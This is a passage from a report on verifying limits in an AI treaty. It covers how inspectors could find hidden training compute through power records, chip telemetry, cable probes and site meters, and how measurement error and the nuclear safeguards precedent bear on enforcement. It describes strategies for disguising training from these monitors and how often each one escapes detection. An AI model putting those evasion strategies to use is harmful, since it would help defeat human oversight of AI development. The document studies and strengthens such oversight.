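Parshall is more optimistic about electricity records. Sixteen H100s use far too much power for a home, so investigators could focus on commercial and industrial customers. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, whereas a training run continues around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six had similarly steady consumption. A site with its own meter would therefore stand out, although the comparison would be better if the sample included buildings with average loads as low as 26 kW.

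Utilities already look for loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kW, a seventh of what 16 H100s use. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at around 4,000 sites, or about 24 kW per site. The utility BC Hydro compared the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. These cases are encouraging for the regulator, but BC Hydro's method depended on the growers stealing power, so it would not detect an AI developer who pays the bill.

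The developer could also put the chips behind the meter of a larger business, where their load would be less conspicuous. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask 16 H100s. Inspectors would then have to visit some of them. If the developer has m hidden sites and inspectors visit a randomly chosen fraction f of the candidates, the chance of finding at least one is

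1 − (1 − f)^m

In Rahman's simulation, reaching 10^25 FLOP of useful compute takes 34 sites. Inspectors would have to visit about 8% of the candidate buildings, or 20,000, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is fewer than the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that the US agency OSHA carries out each year. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes only two sites, so inspectors would have to visit 78% of the candidates, or about 180,000 buildings, for the same chance. That many inspections would take OSHA six years. These figures assume that inspectors never overlook the chips.

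MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They expect training across many small clusters to weaken several ways of searching for hidden sites, though not whistleblower programmes or the tracking of chips from the factory. The electricity figures support MIRI's conclusion for an operation with dozens of sites, but not for a run on two sites, which is the cheapest way to break the treaty draft's ban.

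Parshall's method also needs the utilities' cooperation and misses power generated off the grid. A government could use it to find lawbreakers at home, but it would be little help to foreign inspectors if the government itself were hiding the chips.

### Hiding a large state project

A state that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would probably need a much larger site. Parshall calculates that 10^27 FLOP would take about 20,000 H100s running constantly for two years. They would use 32 MW, and only about fifty American industrial sites, mostly refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, use enough power to mask that. Inspectors could visit all fifty, but grid records alone would miss much of their power use because about half generate their own.

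Parshall's target is to discover a secret project within two years, which is also the length of the longest training run worth starting in Rahman's model. The target is a deadline for inspectors, not an estimate of how long a state could keep the project secret. Construction would give inspectors extra time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the first building at Horinger took 20 months. If a state built a new site in the open and then trained for two years, foreign analysts would have more than three years to notice it. They would have much less time if the state used an existing building or tunnel.

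Researchers disagree about how much such concealment would help. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that some ways of detecting underground construction may not show whether it is for a data centre. They also think a state might be able to generate the power covertly, since 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW before cooling and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of that size difficult to conceal, but do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Seismic sensors might pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only if they are nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

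Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres less likely than underground or industrially disguised ones. A satellite would probably not detect an underwater site's heat except in shallow, calm water, but building and servicing the site would be easier to notice than running it. Large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, and only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables. Other governments can track most of those ships.

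Military sites may be the hardest case. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state may refuse to let rivals inspect bases that might contain AI chips, or may stockpile chips before an agreement begins. Satellite images can show a base's cooling towers and power plant, but a base may have both for other reasons. Even a state that had declared every chip would have trouble proving it without opening those bases to inspectors.

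## Sensors that try to tell training from other work

Inspectors who know about a data centre still have to find out what its chips are doing. The treaty draft forbids large training runs but lets companies run finished models for their users, and both kinds of work can use the same chips. In 2026 researchers published four experiments on telling the two kinds of work apart, using measurements ranging from the chip's own readings to those of a single electricity meter for a whole site.

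### Why training leaves a trace

Chips in a training run use more power while they calculate corrections to the model than while they exchange them. Each round of calculation and exchange is called an iteration. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a statistical model of this cycle to study its effect on power grids. In their model, an iteration lasts about a second. The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of that time, and their power falls by about 30% while they exchange data. Ko and Zhu took the one-second figure from reports on grid disturbances and the other figures from studies of chips at work.

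Real runs vary more than this. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW, a drop of 80%. In a real power trace used in the paper, the largest dips came every 22 seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year-long grid record in which the utility Dominion found a data-centre workload repeating every 2.5 seconds. Engineers had first mistaken it for grid instability.

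When chips run a finished model for users, known as serving or inference, their power fluctuates irregularly, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). This happens because a serving system handles many requests together, and requests join and leave the group at every step.

The training rhythm comes mostly from chips waiting for one another, so a single chip barely shows it. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed the power draw of one A100, which was about 370 watts, by only a few watts. A sensor close to one chip has to rely on other clues, such as the optimiser update, which a chip that only serves users never performs. In this step, the chip applies the corrections to the model at the end of an iteration. The speed of the chip's memory limits the step, so its calculating units are less busy and it briefly draws less power.

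### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia chips measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and activity, and software can collect these readings once a second without slowing the work. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine kinds of reading from nine chip models, in 1,404 runs totaling about 117 chip-hours. The runs covered training and serving AI models, as well as unrelated work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classified each 30-second stretch as training or not.

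Rahman and Tajdari's detector was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth that it had not been trained on, using undisguised work, its accuracy was at least 99%.

The program needs data on how the readings change over time. In a separate test on an H100, a rule based only on the ratio of calculation to memory traffic would have flagged 101 of 286 non-training set-ups, because they had the same ratio as training.

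Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the program to recognise them. They tried 20 families of disguise, which changed how busy the chip looked, reduced its memory use, imitated other programs or mixed training with other work. New disguises often worked at first, and the original program never detected one of them. Retraining on a disguise always brought detection of it back to 100%.

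An inspector will not have examples of every disguise, so the results for unfamiliar disguises matter more than those for familiar ones. The program detected 95.2% of the unfamiliar ones on average in the first four rounds. In the fifth, the attackers had a copy of the previous program and designed their disguises to exploit its weaknesses. Some of these escaped it up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other attacks of this kind, the program detected 43% to 87% of the training in disguises it had not seen.

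Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The program detected at least 99.6% of it in every family, because traffic between the chips provided more clues. This helps regulators, because large training runs need many chips. But the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands.

All these results assume that nobody has falsified the readings. That is reasonable when monitoring cloud customers, who normally don't control the machine's operating system. The chips' owner does control it, and could invent readings or replay them from a lawful job. Rahman and Tajdari would therefore require protected readings, signed transmission and proof that the monitoring software is genuine, all of which depend on tamper protection like that of a licensed chip. Their experiment is good evidence that an honest cloud provider could recognise training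 by its customers, but inspectors could not yet rely on the method in a hostile operator's data centre.

A smaller test showed that measuring power outside the chip could reveal activity that the chip's own telemetry missed. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a household smart plug and compared its total power with the chip's reading. In ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported. Some disguises, however, kept the computer's main processor busy, and the gap between the two readings was then 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work.

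### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They took about ten million measurements per second. An inspector could own such a probe, and its data would never pass through the operator's software.

They made 930 five-second recordings, in which the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did one of 25 other tasks. Their program sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. Always guessing the most common class would have given 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 measurements per second, so a much simpler probe might be enough.

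Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings using four strategies for disguising training as serving. They tested each strategy on a program that had learned from the other three. The program detected at least 99% of the training under three of the strategies. It detected only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which diluted a light form of training with a lot of other work.

Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an optimiser update, which raised detection of the fourth strategy to at least 98%. That figure is weaker evidence than the 99% for the other strategies, because they designed the rule with this strategy in mind. The rule added no false alarms on the recordings they used to set it, but it added some on recordings they had held back.

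Strategies for hiding training reduced training speed by between 28% and 69% on the four models with reported slowdowns. At a 69% reduction, a developer needs more than three times as long to process the same amount of data.

The main limitation is that all the recordings came from one chip. Each also contained a single workload, and every training recording included at least one complete optimiser update. An inspector who watched a chip all day would instead see jobs start, stop and overlap.

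### Learning only the declared work

A program that learns to detect training from examples may also mistake unfamiliar lawful work for training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recreated Gargiulo and Kulp's program from their published data and tested it on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with serving, but it also flagged every recording in which the chip was only reading users' prompts. The version without those examples accepted nearly all the prompt reading but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. The recreated program reached only 91% accuracy on the original data, so this was not an exact test of the published one. Still, the results suggest that 97% accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another operator's chips.

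Kimpson's alternative was a program that learns only the work the operator has declared. The operator lists the work a chip will do, the inspector records the chip doing it, and the program flags anything that looks different, so the inspector doesn't have to predict how the operator might disguise training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with the same kind of probe. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. The program learned from some of these recordings, then scored how unusual each five-second window looked. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold, allowing 5% of their windows to exceed it.

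The hardest case was training that ran alongside the declared serving, on capacity the serving left unused. Kimpson tested this with training that aimed for a quarter, half or three quarters of the chip's time, and the program flagged 100% of the windows. The program also flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every other class of disguise.

In a test of continuous monitoring, the chip alternated between training and serving. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes.

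The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms while the chip was serving, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per hour. At that rate, an inspector would get about 150 false alarms a day from each chip that served continuously.

An alarm also means only that the work is undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This is acceptable if an agreement requires operators to declare everything they run. A company with a few fixed services could do that, but a cloud provider whose customers run whatever they like would find it much harder.

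The method depends on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. A more serious failure can occur if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, because the program can then treat training as normal and raise no extra alarms to reveal the problem.

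If inspectors check the monitor by giving it a known training job, that job has to resemble the kind of hiding they are worried about. Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor could still flag more than 99% of ordinary training while missing all of the hardest hidden run. Inspectors also need to record on several days, because a program that learned from four minutes of serving flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

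Kimpson used one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip. Some windows of the hardest hidden run scored only slightly above the alarm level. None of the disguises was the diluted training that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier experiments. The 100% result shows that the idea works when the inspector has good recordings, but it provides little evidence about whether this monitor would catch an operator who designs a disguise to beat it.

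### A meter for the whole site

One meter at a data centre's power input can cover thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own for serving. In each simulation, one main job used 90% of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to tell whether the main job was training or serving.

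A regular rhythm is easy to find, but real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a changing frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into short, overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

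V = (sum of L − λ × sum of J) / N

N is the number of frames, L measures how much the fluctuation at the chosen frequency stands out in a frame, J is the size of the jump in frequency from one frame to the next, and λ sets the penalty for jumping. Training scores well because its rhythm stands out in every frame and changes slowly. In serving, the strongest frequency in one frame is usually unrelated to the strongest in the next, so any path that follows the peaks loses points for its jumps.

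At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A conventional search for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, which covers about one training iteration, the high and low power cancelled out and detection fell to 32%. The sampling requirement is modest, but a meter that records only hourly or daily consumption could not meet it.

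Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight hiding strategies at 46 settings in total. The method detected at least 95% of the five-minute windows in 43 of those settings. Only a very irregular training schedule hid a large share of windows, and they examined two forms of it over a full day.

| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computing needed | 267% | 93% |
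| Runs detected within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs detected within 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The second form hides more and costs less, so an operator would have no reason to choose the first. About one run in eight escaped the test for the whole day. Each run keeps its own rhythm, and some rhythms are hard to detect in any window. The test would never have flagged most of the runs that escaped, however long the meter ran.

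The extra computing is necessary because a model learns less from the same data on such an irregular schedule. With a 93% penalty, the 2,400 H100s in the smuggling order described earlier would take about 19 days to do ten days' work. Buyers of smuggled servers already accept a similar burden, so this would not stop everyone. The figures come from a model with only 30 million parameters. Better training settings reduced the penalty to 81%, and nobody knows what it would be for a frontier model.

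### Other rhythms and missing ones

Since the data are synthetic, the 1% false-alarm rate is only as realistic as the simulated serving. The meter also detects a rhythm that other work can have. Kimpson and colleagues tried five workloads that did not train a model, including a repeating non-AI calculation and user requests that arrived in regular bursts. Three more elaborate versions of their detector each flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each workload.

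Chips can produce a rhythm of their own, such as one that the A100's power-management system caused every two to three seconds. This rhythm should matter less at a large site, because chips that fluctuate independently partly cancel one another out. The combined fluctuation of N chips grows roughly with √N if they are independent, but with N if they are training in step. For 10,000 chips, that is about 100 times the fluctuation of one chip if they are independent and 10,000 times if they are training in step.

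Inspectors could keep a list of harmless rhythms for each site and ignore them. But Dominion's 2.5-second workload falls within the range of the A100's rhythm, so an inspector who ignored that range might also ignore a real job. Other jobs might be too slow for the detector, which searches for iterations of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The 22-second dips in Jensen and colleagues' trace are far outside that range. Inspectors could widen the search, but each frame would have to be longer.

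Operators also have a lawful reason to remove the rhythm, because large power swings can damage generators. The utility Southern Company now limits swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second to 10 MW per facility, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A training run that drops from 35 MW to 7 MW every second would probably break that limit.

Jensen and colleagues built a battery system for server racks that protects the grid from sudden power swings. When a rack's power suddenly drops by 80%, the draw from the grid changes gradually over 30 seconds or more. This smoothing would also remove most of the signal that a meter at the site's power input could use to detect training. Regulators could hardly treat such batteries as evidence of hiding when utilities are demanding smoother loads.

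Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate battery storage large enough to flatten the power load. They suggest placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. An inspector can do this from a distance if one large battery serves the whole site, but needs a meter in every rack if each rack has its own battery.

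### Who controls the sensor

| Experiment | Sensor | Data | Ordinary training | Hardest hiding strategy | Cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own telemetry, on the operator's hardware | 1,404 real runs, up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected | No overall figure |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Inspector's probe on the chip's power cable | 1,610 recordings, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the added rule | 1.4 to 3.3 times as long |
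| Kimpson | Inspector's probe on the chip's power cable | 23.4 hours, one chip | At least 99.9% detected | 100% when training shares the chip; no diluted training tested | No overall figure |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Inspector's meter at the site's power input | Simulated facility | At least 96% detected | 27% of windows, 87% of runs within a day | 1.9 to 3.7 times the computing |

The percentages can't be used to rank the sensors, because each experiment used different workloads and a different opponent. Comparing the sensors is more useful for showing what an inspector has to trust. Chip telemetry is the most detailed and the cheapest to collect, but the operator's own hardware produces it. The site meter gives only one coarse number for every job in the building combined, but an inspector can own it, seal it and read it without the operator's help.

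The cable probe is a compromise that becomes awkward at large sites. A site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes, each inside a server that the operator's staff have to repair. Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

Precise probes may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical measurements of chips to recover the design of AI models and even users' text. A company that isn't hiding any training might therefore still refuse a fast probe. A slower one could be easier to accept. The accuracy at 38,000 measurements per second suggests that it could still recognise training, but nobody has shown that it would keep model designs and users' text safe.

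Recognising training is also not enough to enforce a limit on FLOP. If a site may train small models, the inspector needs to know how large each run is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing could fit within a site's total energy use. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. In simplified form, the energy allows hidden computing of up to

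H = ((r_high − r_low) × D + E) / r_hidden

D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly need. E is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as cooling, and r_hidden is the energy per hidden operation. Suppose a declared operation could use 1 to 1.3 units of energy, a hidden one uses 1, and E is zero. The operator can then run the declared work at 1 unit per operation and hide 30% more computing without using more energy than the declared work alone could have needed.

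Measurements on A100s gave a much worse result, with the energy total unable to rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule that matched the expected energy use hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions, including letting the inspector repeat the declared work, the upper limit on hidden computing fell to 5.9%.

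If the same percentages applied to the earlier example of 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, an operator could hide about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 41%, which is above the treaty draft's ban. At 5.9%, the operator could hide about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban but 15 times the level at which a developer needs approval.

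## What measurement error does to a limit

Even assuming a perfect meter, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out some hidden computing from energy use. Real sensors add errors. A regulator who sets the alarm threshold high to allow for these errors will miss violations, but a low threshold will lead to accusations against lawful operators.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips, of which 100 are secretly training a model. The regulator uses Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry program, which detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

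true alarms = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,057

Only about 3% of the alarms are right, because lawful chips outnumber those secretly training 999 to 1. If 10,000 of the chips were secretly training, 78% of the program's alarms would be right.

Better detection would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Rahman and Tajdari's program estimates the probability that a chip is being used for training, so a regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before acting, but it would then miss more training. They expect a regulator searching for covert training to tolerate more false alarms than a cloud provider would.

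The regulator could also test the flagged chips again. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, about 98 true alarms and 94 false ones would remain. But a weather simulation that resembles training in the first test will probably resemble it in the second, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the customer's records or a visit.

Grouping alarms by site helps too, because large training runs use many chips together. If all 100 chips were in one building with 1,000 chips, that building would produce about 126 alarms, compared with 31 for a lawful building of the same size. But if the program misclassifies one lawful job, it could set off alarms on every chip that job uses.

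### Pooling a day's evidence

In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the facility meter had a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a lawful site would average about 2.9 false alarms a day and have a 94% chance of at least one. A regulator who acted on an alarm from any single window would accuse nearly every lawful site on a given day.

One solution is to count the flagged windows each day. If each window's errors are independent, a lawful site will have ten or more flagged windows on fewer than one day in 1,000. A developer that hides 95% of its windows will have about 14 flagged a day, and will reach the threshold of ten on roughly 90% of days.

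Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible test, which lets an inspector stop at any time. For each window they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated lawful windows that scored at least as high, and converted it into

e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplies these values and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 lawful ones multiplies the product by about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise an alarm. An average lawful window, with p at one half, multiplies it by 0.7. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated lawful days, consistent with its target of 0.1%. A regulator who restarted it every day at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue would still get about 35 false alarms a year.

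Pooling gains less when the errors are correlated. If any two windows have a correlation of ρ, then n windows are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a day's 288 windows are worth about ten, and no amount of further watching would add much. In the extreme case, a lawful machine with a training-like rhythm produces the same mistake in every window, and pooling only makes the regulator more confident in a false accusation. Kimpson and colleagues found that their simulated windows behaved as if independent, but warn that a real site's background could stay correlated for weeks. They recommend setting the alarm with the site's own recordings from periods known to be free of training.

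Waiting also helps less when the operator adapts. Under the hardest hiding strategy, the detector flagged 2% of windows or fewer in 15 of the 200 simulated runs, barely above the 1% rate for lawful use. If windows were independent, a 2% rate would produce about 173 flags in a month instead of 86, which is an obvious difference in theory. But the inspector would have to know that the site's lawful rate was 1% and not 2%, and a small calibration error would remove the advantage of waiting.

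### The slack above a limit

A limit on FLOP raises a different problem, because the inspector has to estimate an amount. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 20%, and the regulator will accept a 1% chance of accusing a developer who is exactly at the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them are more than 2.33 standard errors too high. The regulator must therefore set

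alarm level = limit × (1 + 2.33 × 0.20) ≈ 1.47 × limit

For the treaty draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, an estimate would have to reach 1.47 × 10^24 FLOP to trigger the alarm. A developer who used exactly 1.47 × 10^24 FLOP would be caught only half the time, because half of all estimates would be lower. A developer whose run was 20% over the limit would be caught about one time in seven.

| Standard error | Alarm level above the limit | Excess at which 95% of violators are caught |
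|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 10% | 23% | 48% |
| 20% | 47% | 118% |
| 30% | 70% | 235% |

The last column grows quickly because the error is a percentage of the true amount, so larger violations also have larger errors. If a government wants to prevent training runs of 10^24 FLOP and the standard error is 20%, it would have to set the legal limit at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to catch 95% of them. Lawful developers would lose more than half of the computing they could otherwise have used.

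A cheaper way to narrow the gap between the limit and the alarm level is to have an alarm lead to an inspection instead of an accusation. A regulator might then accept a 10% chance of a wasted visit, which would lower the alarm level to 26% above the limit.

### From energy to operations

A meter measures energy, while the limits count operations. To convert one into the other, an inspector has to assume how efficiently the chips worked. The usual measure is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that it actually achieves:

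C = n × s × t × u

Here n is the number of chips, s their peak speed, t the time and u the utilisation. If the inspector knows how much power each chip draws, they can calculate the chip-hours, n × t, from the energy reading, but they still have to guess u.

In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, with a ceiling of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. They perform 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is below the treaty draft's ban threshold, and 1.3 × 10^24 at 50%, which is above it. If every utilisation in that range is equally likely, uncertainty about utilisation alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 14.4%. Adding a 2% meter error raises it to only 14.6%, so money spent on a better meter would be wasted unless the inspector also learned more about the work.

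An operator who wants to mislead the inspector can cause a larger error than this. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found that it varied 13.5-fold with the number format, 1.88-fold with the values in the calculation and 1.04-fold with where the chip kept the data. The combination that used the least energy used about a twenty-fifth as much as the one that used the most. They could not vary the chip's voltage, but they assume that doing so would add another factor of about 1.5.

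The remedies that Kimpson and colleagues propose rely on information about the work, not a more accurate meter. Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware would cut the worst case for hidden computing from 116% of the machine's capacity to 34%, but only if the inspector also knew the chip's clock speed. Otherwise the figure stays near 100%, and they say that no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use. Assuming that the hidden work uses as much energy as a real language model, instead of the least energy that arithmetic can use, reduces the figure to 7.1%. That assumption is based on two versions of one small piece of a model.

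### The accuracy of Nvidia's built-in sensor

Many proposals would use the power sensor already in Nvidia's chips. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested this sensor on more than 70 graphics processors and checked those in their laboratory against an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave the accuracy as within 5 watts, but the researchers found that the error was proportional to the power drawn. It was usually up to 5% either way, which is 35 watts for an H100 drawing its full 700.

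They also found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor averages the power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and the chip can be doing something quite different during the other 75. When they ran the same short program four times on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

Uncorrected sensor readings from a single run of a program misstate its energy use by 39% on average. Yang and colleagues reduced this error to about 5% by repeating each program, inserting short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of it, and discarding the first readings. The remaining error came mostly from small manufacturing differences in the resistor that measures the current. It was steady for each chip, so checking the chip's readings once against an accurate meter would allow nearly all of it to be corrected.

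In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) found that Nvidia's monitoring tool correlated much more strongly with a calibrated external meter over longer measurements. They trained 500 small image-recognition models on an H100. The correlation was only 0.64 for single passes through the training data, which took about 12 seconds, but 0.99 for whole training runs.

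Most of the trouble came from missing data. The sensor was working, but the tool that queried it was too slow to record every reading. In 39% of the passes, the tool recorded no more than ten readings when it should have recorded over 100, and the power it reported for those passes was always low. When Kocher and colleagues collected the readings through Nvidia's underlying software library instead, the correlation for single passes rose to 0.99.

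These results are fairly encouraging for limits on long training runs, because weeks of readings average out most of the sampling error. However, a high correlation does not rule out a steady bias, since a sensor that always reads 10% low would still have a correlation of 1. The sensors also miss fast changes. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external alternative, reports that Nvidia's sensors provide a new value only about ten times a second. That is enough to follow a training pattern that repeats every second, but far too slow to replace a cable probe that takes millions of measurements per second.

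### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | What more readings do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A reading that fluctuates around the true value | Reduce it | Measure for longer and average |
| Steady bias | A resistor that makes one chip read 5% low | Nothing | Calibrate against a trusted meter |
| Missing data | A monitoring program that skips readings | Help only if the gaps are unrelated to the work | Log every gap, add a second sensor, assume the worst about the gap |
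| Falsification | An operator who replays readings from a lawful job | Nothing | Sealed sensors that the inspector owns, signed readings, independent checks |

*Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) reports random error and bias separately for a tank at a Japanese nuclear plant. After fifteen years of calibration, the random error was 0.15% and the bias was less than 0.1%. Averaging 100 measurements would cut the random error to 0.015% but would not reduce the bias. A bias does less harm if everyone knows its direction, as with network delay, which can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

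The rule for gaps in the readings should give operators no reason to create them. The inspector could assume that the chips ran at full speed whenever readings were missing. In the example of 1,000 H100s, a gap of 36 hours in 30 days could then account for 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 13 times the level at which the treaty draft requires approval. An honest operator with a broken sensor would have to explain the gap. Early warning of faults would help, and the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes equipment that regularly reports its own condition so that inspectors can find a failure or tampering in time to act.

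No statistical method corrects for readings that an operator has invented. The IAEA relies on tamper-indicating seals, cameras, and cryptographic authentication that assures inspectors that data came from a particular instrument. A broken seal does not prove that anyone has taken nuclear material, so inspectors measure the material again to find out. Computing leaves no material to measure, so an inspector would need saved records of the work and enough trusted hardware to repeat some of it.

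### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA has dealt with measurement error for decades at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. In 1977, an advisory group gave the agency numerical goals for how much material inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, with what probability and with how many false alarms (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The amount for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb after losses in manufacturing.

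At a large plant, 8 kilograms is tiny compared with the measurement error. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that its accounting could be expected to detect:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakes, and σ is the relative measurement error. The 3.29 allows for a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to process about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year. With the standard 1% measurement error, E is 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the goal. Even if the whole plant matched the 0.1% steady error of Hosoma's tank, E would be about 25 kilograms.

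More frequent stocktakes help, because less plutonium passes through between them. With weekly stocktakes, E would be less than 5 kilograms. But a full stocktake at a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the material while it was still moving through the pipes. Someone could also take the plutonium slowly. Eight kilograms over a year is about 150 grams a week, too little for any one stocktake to reveal. If the weekly errors were independent, E for the whole year would be about 34 kilograms. If they all came from the same bias, E would be 246 kilograms again.

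Lyman describes a poor record of accounting for plutonium. By 1994, 69 kilograms were unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, probably because powder had stuck to the equipment. The instrument for measuring this residue had an error of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of 8 kilograms. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and it took more than two years to reduce the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms. At the British plant Thorp, a leak of solution containing 190 kilograms of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months, although the operator had said its nearly continuous accounting system was fully operational.

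Lyman thinks the IAEA should accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, as people do at airport security. His argument is persuasive where the agency can follow up an alarm quickly, but at Tokai the sides disagreed about what the follow-up should involve. An AI treaty would need to settle in advance what inspectors may do after an alarm, including whether they may stop a training run while they investigate.

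Reprocessing is also the hardest part of nuclear accounting, because plutonium in solution has to be measured. Whole fuel bundles can be counted, and the IAEA has detectors that do this as the bundles leave some reactors. Chips can be counted too, whereas FLOP have to be measured, like the plutonium. Inspectors with full access can count the chips in a declared building exactly, and the count sets an upper bound on the computing done there without any assumption about utilisation. A limit written in chips therefore needs much less slack than one written in FLOP, although it also restricts companies that use their chips for work the limit isn't aimed at.

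## Combining controls, and what weakens them over time

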